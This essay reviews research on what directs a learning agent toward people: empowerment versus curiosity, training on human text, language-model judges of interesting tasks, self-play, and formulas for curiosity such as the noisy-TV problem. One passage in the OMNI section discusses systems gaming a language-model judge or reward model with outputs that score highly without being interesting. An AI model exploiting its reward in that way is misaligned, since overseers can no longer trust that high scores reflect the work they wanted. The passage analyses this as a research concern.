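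This works better for mirrors than for memory. In the same essay, Cannell says that a capable agent has to understand itself as a physical part of the world, because otherwise it would overlook that somebody could unplug it. Such an agent's world model will include its own memory. The designer could tell it to leave the memory out, which may be easier than specifying what a person looks like, but that would still add a restriction that isn't in the general formula.

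Leaving out memory wouldn't solve the problem of pebbles either. Eight pebbles that the robot can place light or dark side up also give it 8 bits, and pebbles are part of the outside world. Cannell writes that the infant seeks to control "important" hidden quantities, but the formula has no term for importance. It counts turning over a pebble and persuading a parent as one bit each if each has two equally controllable results. The world model could favor parents by tracking what they believe and ignoring which way up the pebbles are, which it would do if the agent had learned mostly about people. That seems likely in a crowded kitchen, but in a gravel yard the agent might need something else to start it learning about people.

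### Whether a newborn can tell what will empower it

The formula also counts actions that an agent has no way of finding. Cannell points out that some sequence of keystrokes, if he typed it now, would give him control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Measured by channel capacity, he is already almost as empowered as if he had the money. Similarly, some sequence of movements of a newborn's larynx would produce a spoken request for a bottle. Cannell answers that practical agents use approximations, and that a good approximation would count only results the agent could realistically reach. To do this, the agent needs a fairly accurate model of the world and of itself, which a newborn doesn't have.

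Byrnes's main objection, in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, is that infants "cannot realistically calculate" which actions will lead to empowerment. He thinks evolution has given people a set of cruder drives that together have roughly the same effect. For instance, an innate fear of heights keeps an infant from falls that would leave it with far fewer options, and the infant doesn't have to know this. A drive to attend to faces would be another example, because learning about people is useful to a newborn long before it could discover why.

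Part of the literature on empowerment agrees with him. Klyubin and colleagues note that an evolved agent can behave as though it were maximising empowerment without knowing anything about it. In comments under his essay, Cannell likewise says that evolution produced various approximations of empowerment. If those approximations can be specific to a subject, a face detector could be one of them, and the theory would predict the drive that Cannell calls unnecessary. He resists this idea for status, which he says is not truly innate but learned very early in childhood.

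When the two men returned to the question in a later exchange of comments, Byrnes asked whether it is empowering to put a set of lock picks in your pocket in the morning. It might be if you get locked out that afternoon, but it might be disempowering if a police officer searches you, and on a remote mountain the picks are just extra weight. The answer depends on where you will be later, and a newborn, unlike an adult, can't guess that.

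His other example was about bats. Newborn bats flap their arms constantly, he wrote, and human infants don't, although flapping is of no immediate use to either. If both had only a general drive for influence, he couldn't see how the bat would discover that it should practise flapping. He thinks bats have an innate drive to flap and human infants have innate drives to grasp, stand and walk. He had assumed that bats raised away from other bats would flap too, but said he hadn't checked.

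Cannell replied that estimates of empowerment are always relative to what the agent knows at the time, so it doesn't need to foresee what will happen later. A newborn's estimates are about things like flailing its limbs, making sounds and moving its head. It tries out movements, learns which ones it can control and builds on those. This process produces flailing in a human infant and flapping in a bat, whose arms are long and built for it. He allowed that bats might also start with some wiring for simple flaps, which learning could then improve, but he thinks such built-in knowledge matters less in animals whose brains do more learning. He estimated the total learning at around $10^{25}$ operations for a human and $10^{21}$ for a cat.

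Byrnes then argued that to explain an animal's action by empowerment, one has to show that the animal has come to believe, at least implicitly, that the action is empowering. If the action is empowering but the animal doesn't know it, the animal has no reason to act on that fact. He applied this to Cannell's young dog and cat, which had invented a chasing game. Cannell had explained that the cat runs because the dog has pinned it before, and it has learned that being pinned leaves it with few options. Byrnes accepted that this might explain why the cat tries not to lose, but he said it didn't explain why two animals with nothing to compete for would start a fight when they could have ignored each other.

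The same distinction applies to people. A baby's parents are clearly its most powerful means of getting things done, but to explain why a newborn would attend to them, Cannell needs a way for the newborn to find this out. Crying may provide one, since babies cry anyway and parents come when they do. After enough repetitions, even a simple learner could learn that crying brings results. This route requires a reflex to cry and a parent who responds, but not a face detector.

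Cannell's essay gives another answer, that curiosity comes before control. An untrained agent can't yet predict what its actions will do, he writes, so it can't steer towards positions of influence until it has learned how its body works and explored its surroundings. This brings back Byrnes's original worry. If curiosity guides the agent at first, it will have whatever trouble with Rule 110 and pebbles its curiosity formula allows, and empowerment can help only after the agent has learned something about the world. Byrnes, too, thinks a social-attention drive may matter only early on.

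The exchange ends with Byrnes comparing two hypothetical learning agents in identical bodies, both with a general reward for empowerment. One also gets extra rewards for a few skills known to suit that body, such as standing. Byrnes thought this agent would learn everything the other did, but faster and more reliably, and he asked whether Cannell agreed. He also hoped they weren't having a silly argument in which one side insists that empowerment explains more than 0% of behaviour and the other that it explains less than 100%.

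This would be the same as the experiment with two household robots if the extra reward were for looking at faces. But for standing, Byrnes predicts only that the extra reward makes learning faster and more reliable. Cannell had already accepted that an innate circuit might speed up learning for speech. Byrnes's stronger claim is that an agent without the drive might never study people at all. He can argue that attention to people differs from standing in this respect because an infant has only one body to learn about but many things to study besides people.

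### Evidence from games and grid worlds

Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, compared several motives by how well they match the way humans play. They recorded seven kinds of agent in three Atari games and a Minecraft tree-chopping task. Some had learned to increase their score, some to satisfy a form of curiosity, and some to do both. One acted at random and one did nothing. The recordings covered 26 agent-game pairings and about 2.1 billion time steps. For each pairing, the researchers calculated afterwards how much the agent had achieved of each motive, such as empowerment or information gain.

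To measure similarity to humans, they shrank every screen image to eight by eight pixels with four levels of brightness. They then counted the distinct images that both the agent and the human players had seen, and divided by the number that either had seen. Across the 26 pairings, the measures correlated with human similarity and with the score as follows (1 is a perfect correlation).

| Measure | Correlation with human similarity | Correlation with score |
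|---|---|---|
| Input entropy (how varied the images were) | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Information gain (how much the agent could have learned about the game's rules) | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Score in the game | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Empowerment | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Empowerment ranked last for human similarity, just behind the score. Cannell knew of this result in January 2022 and gave it as a reason he was unsure whether curiosity or empowerment better describes human learning. He was less careful in an essay later that year, where he cited the same work to claim that empowerment and its variants explain human behaviour better than the score does. The figures support that claim for input entropy and information gain, but not for empowerment itself.

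But the result is only weak evidence against Cannell. Matusch and colleagues measured empowerment one step ahead, so they would have missed any influence that takes longer to show. They also measured how much the agents used their options, whereas Cannell's definition concerns how many options an agent has. None of the agents had learned to seek empowerment, and none of the four tasks required them to talk to or understand anyone. The comparison with human players shows where people go in a game, not what motivates them, because two players can see the same images for different reasons. Cannell also cautioned that the ranking might be specific to the researchers' approximation of empowerment.

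Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, tested the motives more directly by rewarding agents for each one. Their agents moved around a small grid with walls, slippery ice that sent them in unpredictable directions, and lava that ended the episode. Each agent started in a corner whose only exit was a gap between walls and lava. The simpler kind of agent, which kept a table of where each action had led, ran for five rounds of 10,000 steps each.

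With a reward for information gain, this agent explored the most thoroughly, but it often died because it kept trying to learn how the unpredictable ice behaved and slid into the lava. With a reward for empowerment alone, it stayed where it started and never died. When the researchers added the two rewards, the agent explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it learned that it couldn't control what happened there. This gave a better ratio of places discovered to deaths.

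A more sophisticated agent, which learned its own world model from images, behaved similarly. Rewarded for empowerment, it explored the corner room but never got through the gap. In other grids without randomness, it settled into what Mantiuk and colleagues call a "comfort zone", well away from walls and lava. It did better in grids with randomly moving obstacles, where it had to keep moving to stay in control. The agent rewarded for information gain became absorbed in watching the randomly moving walls. When the researchers later gave the agents goals to reach in new grids, those rewarded for both empowerment and information gain generally did at least as well as those rewarded for only one.

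These results support part of Cannell's case, since empowerment steered agents away from randomness that had captured the attention of curious ones. But he also holds that curiosity follows from empowerment, because exploring now gives an agent more influence later, and curiosity didn't follow here. The table-keeping agent calculated its influence only one step ahead, so what lay beyond the gap couldn't affect its reward. An agent that looked further ahead might have left the corner, though it would have needed some idea of what was outside.

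An agent that stays where it already has control will learn about people only if they come to it. Parents come to an infant's cot many times a day, but a robot switched on in an empty warehouse would have to go and look for people.

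## The case that training on human data does the directing

A language model doesn't have to seek out information about people, because people wrote nearly everything it learns from. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are first trained for a long period on books, websites and other text, after which they can discuss divorce or dishwashers at length. Their programmers didn't reward them for noticing faces or voices. This suggests a third answer to the question that divides Byrnes and Cannell. If an AI's data are already about people, it may need neither a social-attention drive nor a well-chosen general motive to lead it to them.

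### Predicting the next word

A language model learns by guessing how a text continues. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feeds a stretch of them to a neural network. The network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program then checks which token really came next and adjusts the network slightly, so that it would have given that token a higher probability. The penalty for each guess is

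$$\text{loss} = -\log_2 p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far}).$$

The loss is one bit for a token to which the network assigned a probability of one half, and four bits for a token to which it assigned one sixteenth. Training repeats this calculation over an enormous amount of text and adjusts the network to lower the average loss.

Suppose the text reads, "Tom left his keys in the drawer and went out. Mia moved them to the box. Tom came back and looked in the", and the next word is "drawer". A network that tracks only where the keys are will predict "box", while one that also tracks what Tom believes will predict "drawer". If tracking Tom's belief raises the network's probability for the right word from one sixteenth to one half, its loss on that word falls by three bits. In novels, emails and instruction manuals, the next word often depends on what somebody wants or knows, or on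 what they are doing with a tool.

The formula treats all tokens alike. If the same network were trained on rows of the cellular automaton Rule 110, it would learn only about Rule 110, so its knowledge of people comes entirely from its training text.

Unlike Byrnes's curious agent, a language model in training also doesn't have to choose between pebbles and verbs, because it doesn't pick its own documents. People made that choice earlier, when they decided what to write about, and they have written far more about one another than about Rule 110.

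Language models' results impress even people who expect something better to replace them. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article about such people, accepts that the best models had to build complex representations of language to predict tokens as well as they do. According to Brown University's *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets* (2026), language models have "by many measures" passed Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation. The Brown researchers question whether this makes the models intelligent. But a machine that can pass for a person in conversation has learned a good deal about people, so an AI can understand people without a social-attention drive. Byrnes cares about whether an AI can have general intelligence without one, and that depends on how capable language models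 can become.

### Why Byrnes sets language models aside

Byrnes doesn't treat language models as a counterexample, because his claim is about what he calls brain-like AGI, a future AI that learns from scratch by algorithms like the brain's, with a reward function to steer it. In his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that language models and brain-like AGI get their abilities in different ways.

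Language-model training, Byrnes writes, involves a "magical transmutation of observations into behavior". When the next letter in the training text is "a", training makes the network more likely to output "a" in the same situation. People don't turn observations into actions this directly. Hearing a neighbour say a word may help the brain predict that word next time, but the prediction doesn't supply the commands the brain must send to the mouth to say it. People do imitate one another, but in Byrnes's view they do it because they want to. They may take up skateboarding if they see a hero do it, but be put off if they see an enemy do it.

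He gives the example of watching Ahmed stand in a queue and come away with ice cream. An observer with no social instincts learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but has no reason to queue unless he already wants some. A language model doesn't need to want anything for reading about a thousand people like Ahmed to make it more likely to write what they would have written.

Byrnes estimates that if a current language model does something skilful, 99% of the explanation is that people would produce similar output in similar circumstances. He illustrates this with partly invented figures for the probability that a model outputs a correct answer to a difficult mathematical problem:

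| Stage of training | Probability of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Before any training | $10^{-50}$ |
| After predicting human text | 0.1% |
| After training on human or AI ratings of its answers | 1% |
| After reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers | 30% |

On these figures, the probability doubles about 164 times, and about 156 of those doublings come from predicting human text. Byrnes adds that the balance could change if companies greatly expand the last stage, which rewards the model for success regardless of the method it uses.

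If the household robot had a brain-like design and a library, it could learn a lot about people. Byrnes doesn't dispute that predicting text would improve its world model. But its reward would still determine what it did, including whether it opened another book or went off to compute Rule 110. Human text would shape only what a brain-like AGI knows, and only as long as someone kept choosing its books, whereas in a language model it also determines most of what the system does.

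In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (March 2026), Byrnes also imagines sealing a "country of geniuses" inside a datacentre for a hundred years, with a virtual world to live in and no new information from outside. He thinks real geniuses would come out with entirely new sciences and schools of philosophy, but language models wouldn't if their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stayed fixed and they could only add notes to the text in front of them.

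Byrnes's reason is that imitating a learner at each stage differs from learning. Suppose a network watches a game-playing program improve over a million rounds of the Atari game Breakout and learns to predict its moves. Once the network's weights are frozen, it can't reproduce how another million rounds would have changed the program. Similarly, he thinks a language model can imitate someone who has spent a month studying a branch of mathematics, but not the process by which that person learned it. He says this doesn't rule out superintelligence in systems built on language models, since engineers might add some other way for them to keep learning.

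He also points out that people invented language, mathematics and science "without angels dropping new training data from the heavens". The first people to talk had no texts to learn from, so human writing can't be the only thing that directs a general intelligence towards people. But this doesn't show what did direct them. They may have had a social-attention drive, been useful to one another in the way Cannell describes, or just lived close together.

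### If he is right, and if he is wrong

In *Foom & Doom 1*, the companion essay, Byrnes predicts that language models will never lead to superintelligence, whatever engineers add to them. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI, which starts from random settings and may need no more computing power than a single gaming graphics card. If he is right, the first powerful AGI will start out knowing as little as a newborn, and the success of language models will be little evidence about whether it needs a social-attention drive.

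A brain-like AGI could still learn from human data. Byrnes's argument is about the algorithm, and a designer who used a new algorithm could keep the AGI in a crowded kitchen or start it off with films and recorded conversations. Byrnes has also discussed putting an already trained model at the centre of a brain-like AGI and attaching the reward to concepts inside it. Engineers can do this, unlike genes, because they can examine a trained network before they write the reward.

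Byrnes admits that he could be wrong about language models. If their descendants do become generally intelligent, his broader claim will be false, because there will be a general intelligence that never had the drive. But that wouldn't prove Cannell right, because neither curiosity nor empowerment would have led the AI to people. It would have been trained from the start on human writing it didn't choose.

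That lack of choice is disappearing, because researchers now let some systems decide what to practise. Once a language model does that, Byrnes's question about what directs a system applies to it too.

### An endless supply of dull tasks

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) begins with an agent that chooses tasks by learning progress, practising whatever it has recently been getting better at. The agent therefore avoids tasks that are too hard or that it has already mastered. But there is still an unlimited number of tasks it could learn that nobody would want it to. It might spend forever "rearranging silverware in slightly new configurations", because each new arrangement offers a little progress. This is much the same worry as in Byrnes's pebbles example.

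The researchers doubt that anyone can solve the problem with a better formula. If a programmer rewards novelty, for instance, the agent can produce any number of trivial variations that the formula scores as new. They propose using a language model to judge what is interesting instead. People write about what interests and bores them, so a model trained on their writing should have learned their standards.

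Their system tracks the agent's success rate on each task and how fast that rate is changing, and has the agent practise the fast-changing tasks more often. It also gives a language model a description of the simulated world and a list of what the agent can already do. The language model then labels each remaining task by whether people would find it interesting to learn next. If a task is labelled boring, the system multiplies its chance of selection by 0.001.

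The main test took place in Crafter, a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft, in which players gather materials and make tools. The researchers took 15 tasks from the game that they considered interesting. To these they added 90 dull tasks, made by changing a number (such as collecting seven pieces of wood instead of one), and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. They also ran tests in BabyAI, where an agent follows written instructions on a small grid, and in AI2-THOR, a realistic simulated kitchen. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs.

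| Test | Tasks chosen at random | Learning progress | Learning progress plus language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting tasks (of 15) | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, interesting and dull tasks (of 105) | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI (of 1,364) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR kitchen (no fixed number) | 0 | 2 | 13 |

The language model clearly helped. But learning progress alone led the agent to 9 of the 15 interesting tasks, even though dull ones outnumbered them six to one. The dull tasks slowed the agent down but didn't trap it. An endless supply of dull tasks, like the arrangements of silverware, could do more harm than Crafter's 90.

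The kitchen result is less dramatic than it looks, because the gap between 2 and 13 partly reflects how hard the tasks were, which has little to do with human taste. The language model (GPT-4) made up the tasks as well as judging them, and it suggested sensible next steps, such as slicing a potato with a knife. The agent that relied on learning progress had to choose from random combinations of actions, most of which were too hard for it. One involved putting a spatula in a pot and a knife in a microwave.

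Zhang and colleagues also replaced the language model with a perfect judge that used their own classification of the tasks. The perfect judge did hardly any better, which means that the language model's judgements had nearly always matched theirs. However, the matches were mostly in treating repetition as dull. The language model also dealt well with dull tasks that joined two tasks together or described one task in different words. In Crafter, a programmer might have got a similar benefit from a rule to skip any task that differs from a known one only by a number. The argument for human judgement is stronger in a real kitchen, where nobody could list every kind of dull task in advance.

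None of these worlds contains anyone to talk to, so the experiments don't show whether human standards would lead an agent to people. They are relevant to whether those standards would lead it to technology. The kitchen agent, guided by GPT-4's suggestions, practised with knives and looked for the coffee machine.

A follow-up system, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), uses a language model to write new tasks and the code for the worlds they take place in. Since the language model can't read the whole archive of earlier tasks at once, the system finds the ones most similar to each new task. The language model then judges whether the new task is different enough from those and worth learning. The designers compare this to researchers searching the literature to see if somebody has already had their idea.

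Zhang and colleagues themselves point out a weakness in relying on a judge. A system trained to invent tasks that a language model rates as interesting might learn to invent tasks that get high ratings without being interesting. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes makes the same objection to reward models, which are networks trained to predict human ratings. He argues that a system that optimises hard enough against one will find strange outputs that score highly. Zhang and colleagues suggest updating the judge with fresh human opinions as often as necessary. In that case, the initial human data wouldn't be enough, and people would have to keep directing the system.

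### Models that set their own problems

In self-play, a system improves by competing with itself. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses self-play to test what human documents contribute when a language model invents its own exercises. One model takes two roles. As the Challenger, it reads a passage from a document and writes a question whose answer is in the passage. As the Reasoner, it tries to answer without seeing the passage.

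The Reasoner gets a reward for each correct answer. The Challenger gets the most reward for questions that the Reasoner answers correctly half the time. If $p$ is the fraction of the Reasoner's attempts that are correct, the Challenger's reward for a valid question is

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{\big(p(1-p)-0.25\big)^2}{0.02}\right).$$

The Reasoner makes eight attempts at each question. The Challenger gets the full reward of 1 if four answers are correct, about 0.82 if six are, and only about 0.04 if all eight are, because the question was too easy. The Challenger therefore has to write harder questions as the Reasoner improves.

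Like the curiosity that Byrnes describes, this formula doesn't favor any subject. It rewards questions of the right difficulty, and a question about gravel can be as difficult as one about grief. The subject comes from the documents. The researchers collected 20,000 of them, on mathematics and general topics, and the program picks passages at random, so the model never chooses what to read.

Liu and colleagues trained four models in this way and gave them examinations in mathematics and general reasoning before and after.

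| Model | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0% | 48.7% |
| OctoThinker-3B-Hybrid-Base | 14.7% | 25.2% |
| OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base | 20.5% | 32.4% |

Liu and colleagues' system, which uses documents, improved every model more than two earlier methods that use none. In R-Zero, the model makes up questions from what it already knows. In Absolute Zero, it sets itself programming problems and runs the code to check its answers. When Liu and colleagues removed the documents from their system, the models improved less.

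The paper gives two reasons why a model without documents tends to stall or get worse. Its mistakes accumulate because it trains on questions and answers that it made up and cannot check. The Challenger also knows only what the Reasoner knows, so it has trouble surprising the Reasoner, and its questions become simpler and more repetitive. With documents, the two roles kept making each other better throughout the 640 rounds of training. An early version of the Reasoner answered 55% of an early Challenger's questions correctly but only 35% of a late Challenger's, while a late Reasoner answered 85% of the early Challenger's.

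Byrnes feared that an undirected agent would find too much to study, but the models without documents ran out of new things to ask. The accumulating mistakes are a kind of drift, but toward error rather than toward some fascinating subject that people have overlooked. Absolute Zero comes closest to the agent Byrnes imagines, because it can check any number of facts about Rule 110 by running code. A model that spent its time on these facts might learn a great deal.

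However, the examinations consist of problems that people set for one another, from school arithmetic to graduate science, so a model that became an expert on cellular automata would get almost no credit. They also favour a model that practises on human documents, which cover similar subjects. The experiment shows that human documents help a model do well at human examinations, but it doesn't separate the benefit of human material from the benefit of having any outside source to check against.

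The models without documents had also trained on a vast amount of human text before the experiment, so it compares some human data with more of it. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* gives AlphaZero as an example of learning without human data. The program started from random settings and reached expert level at board games by playing against itself, though people had chosen which games it would play and what counted as winning.

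### Agents with nothing to do

If human text gives a language model lasting interests, they should show when it has no assigned task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI three times each with the instruction "You have no external task and can do what you want". Each run lasted ten cycles, and at the end of each cycle the model wrote itself a note to read at the start of the next. It could also store memories and send messages to a human operator, who usually only replied.

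The 18 runs fell into three groups. In seven, the model gave itself a project and carried it out. One run of OpenAI's o3 began with how ants find routes, moved on to an algorithm in which simulated ants also leave warning scents, and ended with the model looking for bugs in the program it had written. In four runs, the model experimented on itself. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin its next cycle by sending the operator a message, but it began by rereading its description of itself, and it spent the following cycle analysing the mistake. In the other seven, the model turned almost at once to philosophical questions about its own nature.

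These are human pursuits, and Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training data and design, so there is no need to assume real self-awareness. None of the groups consists of models absorbed in a cellular automaton. Yet in 11 of the 18 runs the model's main subject was itself, which is uncomfortably close to Byrnes's picture of an agent that ignores the world and explores patterns in its own mind. The models used human language and ideas from human philosophy, but they weren't strongly drawn to people. The operator was the only person they could message, and the average number of messages per run ranged from 8.3 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.7 for o3.

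The set-up encouraged some of this. The instructions described each model as an autonomous agent "designed for continuous exploration" that existed in cycles, but it had little to explore except its own memory. A person alone in a bare room with a diary might also become introspective. The experiment also lasted only ten cycles, and nothing the models did earned a reward or changed their weights, so it shows what they were already inclined to do, not how a curiosity drive would have changed them over months.

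The differences between models are more informative. All three runs of GPT-5 and all three of o3 produced projects, while all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 turned to the model's own nature. All these models learned from a great deal of human writing, so human writing in general can't explain the difference. Each company selects its own text and then trains its model further, and those choices presumably account for it. Human data seem to limit a model to the very large range of subjects people have written about, without determining which of them it takes up.

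### Whether a human target is needed

These cases show that human data help, but none shows that the data are indispensable. An agent guided by learning progress alone found more than half of Crafter's interesting tasks, and AlphaZero became an expert without any human examples. The strongest evidence, from language models, shows that human data can be enough for learning about people, but leaves open whether something else would also have been enough. To find out, researchers would have to put a learner trained without human text among people and see whether it took an interest in them.

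More generally, we should expect an agent to need some target derived from people if it is to study what they care about. The researchers decided which Crafter tasks were interesting, and examiners decided which questions were worth asking. A system without information about such preferences can match them only by luck, or because some general motive happens to favor the same things. Cannell believes that empowerment is such a motive. Anyone who doubts this should expect the system to need another source of information about what matters to people, and a large collection of their writing contains more of that information than any face detector.

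It is harder to say whether supplying that writing amounts to specifying attention to people in advance. For a language model, it doesn't in the sense that matters to Byrnes and Cannell. A social-attention drive is part of the learner and would favour people over pebbles in any surroundings. A language model's training formula has no such preference, and the model would learn Rule 110 just as readily if trained on it. The text serves as the learner's surroundings, like the crowded kitchen. But designers who collect billions of pages of human writing have chosen those surroundings, and so have decided what their system will learn about at least as firmly as if they had written a reward for it, even if they only wanted the text because it was plentiful.

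The distinction is less clear when a trained model directs another learner. The agent in Crafter didn't read any human text, but a model judging its tasks was in place before its first step and made dull ones a thousand times less likely, much as Byrnes's Steering Subsystem influences what the cortex learns. For the agent, this is a built-in preference for what people find interesting, even though no programmer defined what that is.

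Byrnes's own proposal also relies on human data. He suggests using a speech detector, which engineers build by training it on recordings of people talking. A designer who took his advice would be adding a social-attention drive to the reward, but human data would have determined what that drive responds to.

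## What each formula for curiosity implies about Rule 110

Byrnes could leave open how curiosity works in detail, but a programmer building a curious robot has to choose a formula. Under some of the four common kinds, the robot would lose interest in Rule 110 almost at once, while under others it might stay interested indefinitely. The formulas also give different results for random noise such as television static, which has caused curious agents trouble in practice.

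### Four rewards and a musical toy

Suppose the household robot finds a toy with a button, and each press plays one of four tunes. Before a press, the robot's world model gives each tune a probability, $p_{\text{old}}$. After hearing tune $x$, the robot updates its model, and the probabilities become $p_{\text{new}}$. The four rewards for that press are as follows.

| Reward | Formula | What earns most |
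|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | $-\log_2 p_{\text{old}}(x)$ | Results the robot didn't expect |
| Count-based novelty | $1/\sqrt{N(x)}$, where $N(x)$ is how often $x$ has occurred so far | Results it has rarely met |
| Information gain | $\sum_y p_{\text{new}}(y)\,\log_2 \dfrac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}$ | Results that change its predictions a lot |
| Learning progress | $\log_2 p_{\text{new}}(x) - \log_2 p_{\text{old}}(x)$ | Results it has just become better at predicting |

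Prediction error is the same quantity as a language model's loss, but an agent given this reward seeks out places where the loss is high. The square root in the second formula is one common choice. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, require only that the reward shrink as a result becomes more familiar. They measure information gain as in the table, by how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, trace both prediction error and learning progress to two 1991 papers by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber.

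The agents in *Merits of Curiosity* estimate probabilities by counting. With four tunes, the estimate for each tune is (times it has played + 0.25) / (total presses + 1), so the robot starts at 25% for every tune. If the first press plays tune A, its estimate for A rises to 62.5% and the others fall to 12.5% each. The next table compares that first press with the 101st, both for a toy that chooses at random (and has played each tune 25 times in the first 100 presses) and for a toy that always plays A.

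| Reward | First press | 101st press, random toy | 101st press, toy that always plays A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0.01 bits |
| Count-based novelty | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Information gain | 0.45 bits | 0.0002 bits | Almost 0 |
| Learning progress | 1.32 bits | 0.04 bits | 0.0001 bits |

After a hundred presses, the robot has nothing left to learn from the random toy, but prediction error still gives it the full two bits each time. Information gain has almost vanished. Learning progress has also shrunk, but it remains well above information gain because the robot raises its estimate for a tune a little whenever it hears it, which makes it seem to have become better at predicting that tune. Comparing average errors over longer stretches reduces this effect.

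Schmidhuber later described compression progress, which is closely related to learning progress. The agent stores a record of everything it has observed, as compactly as its world model allows, and its reward is the number of bits by which an improved model shortens that record. An agent that discovers that ten old puzzles had the same solution would be rewarded for all ten, whereas the formula in the table would reward it only for the latest observation.

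Bhaskara and Wang start from a similar idea, rewarding each update for how much it improves the model's predictions of everything the agent has seen. Over the agent's whole life these rewards add up to something simple, because the improvements in between cancel out:

$$\text{total reward} = \sum_t \big(\text{error on experience } t \text{ when it happened} - \text{error the final model makes on it}\big).$$

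Static adds almost nothing to this total, because the final model predicts it as badly as the first one did. Anything the agent could predict from the start adds nothing either. The total comes from things the agent predicted badly at first and later learned to predict.

### The noisy television

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) gave agents prediction error as their only reward in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games. The agents often played well even though they weren't rewarded for scoring points. One got through 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* When two curious agents played Pong against each other, their rallies grew so long that they broke the program running the game.

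The researchers give game designers some of the credit. A good game leads a curious player from one thing to the next, so curiosity often leads to success in places that people have designed. A robot in an ordinary house might also benefit, since people have filled the house with things that respond when pressed or turned.

The same study tested a well-known thought experiment about curiosity. An agent had to get through a nine-room maze to a goal in the farthest room. When it was rewarded only for reaching the goal, it never got there. When it was also rewarded for prediction error, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched the television to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal reliably with enough training.

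The agent in the maze held the remote control, so it could produce its own surprises at any time, as Byrnes's agent could by running Rule 110 in its head.

*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) gives a short history of the remedies researchers have tried. The earliest was to reward learning progress, meaning errors that fall over time. Another was to have the agent predict only those features of the scene that its own actions can affect. That should filter out clouds, but when Burda and colleagues tested such an agent in their maze, the television slowed it too, which makes sense when the agent controls the channel. A third remedy has the agent predict the output of a fixed, randomly generated network rather than what happens next. The same picture always produces the same output, so the agent can learn it, but each new picture gives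 the agent a new output to learn.

Bhaskara and Wang compared several of these rewards on a grid of 900 cells, each with a picture of 200 black or white pixels. Cells in one half always showed the same picture, while the pictures in the other half changed at random on every visit. The agents started on the border and took 35,000 steps. The researchers then measured how badly each agent's world model predicted the pictures in the unchanging half, averaging over five runs.

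| Reward | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| None (the agent wandered at random) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Count-based novelty | 5.59 |
| Learning progress, measured over one update | 2.94 |
| Error in predicting a fixed random network from the picture | 6.84 |
| Error in predicting a fixed random network from the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Prediction error minus the error expected to remain after training | 1.86 |

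A model that guessed "half lit" for every pixel would score about 7.07, so the agent rewarded for prediction error had learned nothing about the learnable half. It had spent nearly all its time among the random pictures. The agent rewarded for learning progress over a single update did much better, but still worse than one that wandered at random. Part of the reason, as with the musical toy, is that a single update makes the model look a little better even when it has only fitted noise.

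The last row shows the reward that *Curiosity-Critic* proposes. A second network, the critic, trains alongside the world model and learns to predict how much error will remain at each cell once further training no longer helps. The agent's reward is its current error minus that prediction. The critic learns quickly because it only has to estimate how hard the next picture is to predict, not the picture itself. It estimated the unpredictability of the random half to within 5% after about 400 steps. Over the last 5,000 steps, this agent spent 71% of its time in the learnable half, compared with 43% for the random wanderer.

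The grid is tiny, and Bhaskara and Wang haven't yet tried their method in anything like a house. But the principle is sound. A curious agent can learn to ignore noise without an interest in people if its reward depends on what it is able to learn. A designer worried only about noise would therefore have little reason to add a social-attention drive.

### Eight facts about Rule 110

Studying static doesn't help anyone predict it, whereas Rule 110's table gives the next row exactly. A reward that works well for one may therefore work badly for the other.

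An agent that knows the form of the rule but not the eight outputs in its table has eight bits to learn. In the pattern that grows from a single live cell, seven of the eight combinations of three cells occur by row 2, and the last, 101, occurs in row 3. By the time row 4 appears, the agent has seen the output for every combination. From then on, prediction error, information gain and learning progress for the next row are all zero, so an agent curious only about the next step would lose interest in Rule 110.

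Count-based novelty is the exception, because a row can be new to the agent even when the agent knows exactly how it was produced. A row of 100 cells has about $10^{30}$ possible settings, so the agent could start from a different one every second without running out. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a similar trap, a television that shows an endless series of new images. A curious agent might ignore a television that flips at random between a few familiar pictures but watch this one forever.

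A neural network usually doesn't know the form of the rule in advance, and it may not learn the simplest explanation of its data. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, trained copies of a small language model, GPT-2, to predict elementary cellular automata. Each row depends only on the one before it, but the models trained on complicated rules also used earlier rows. The researchers think these models learned something more complex than the eight-entry table. A real agent might therefore need far more than four rows to learn to predict the next one, though it would eventually succeed.

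### Looking further ahead

The agent has more questions to answer if it tries to predict a cell several steps ahead. After one step, a cell depends on three cells of the present row. After two steps it depends on five, because each neighbour depends on its own neighbours, and after $t$ steps it depends on $2t+1$. A lookup table for the answers would need an entry for every possible setting of those cells, or $2^{2t+1}$ entries.

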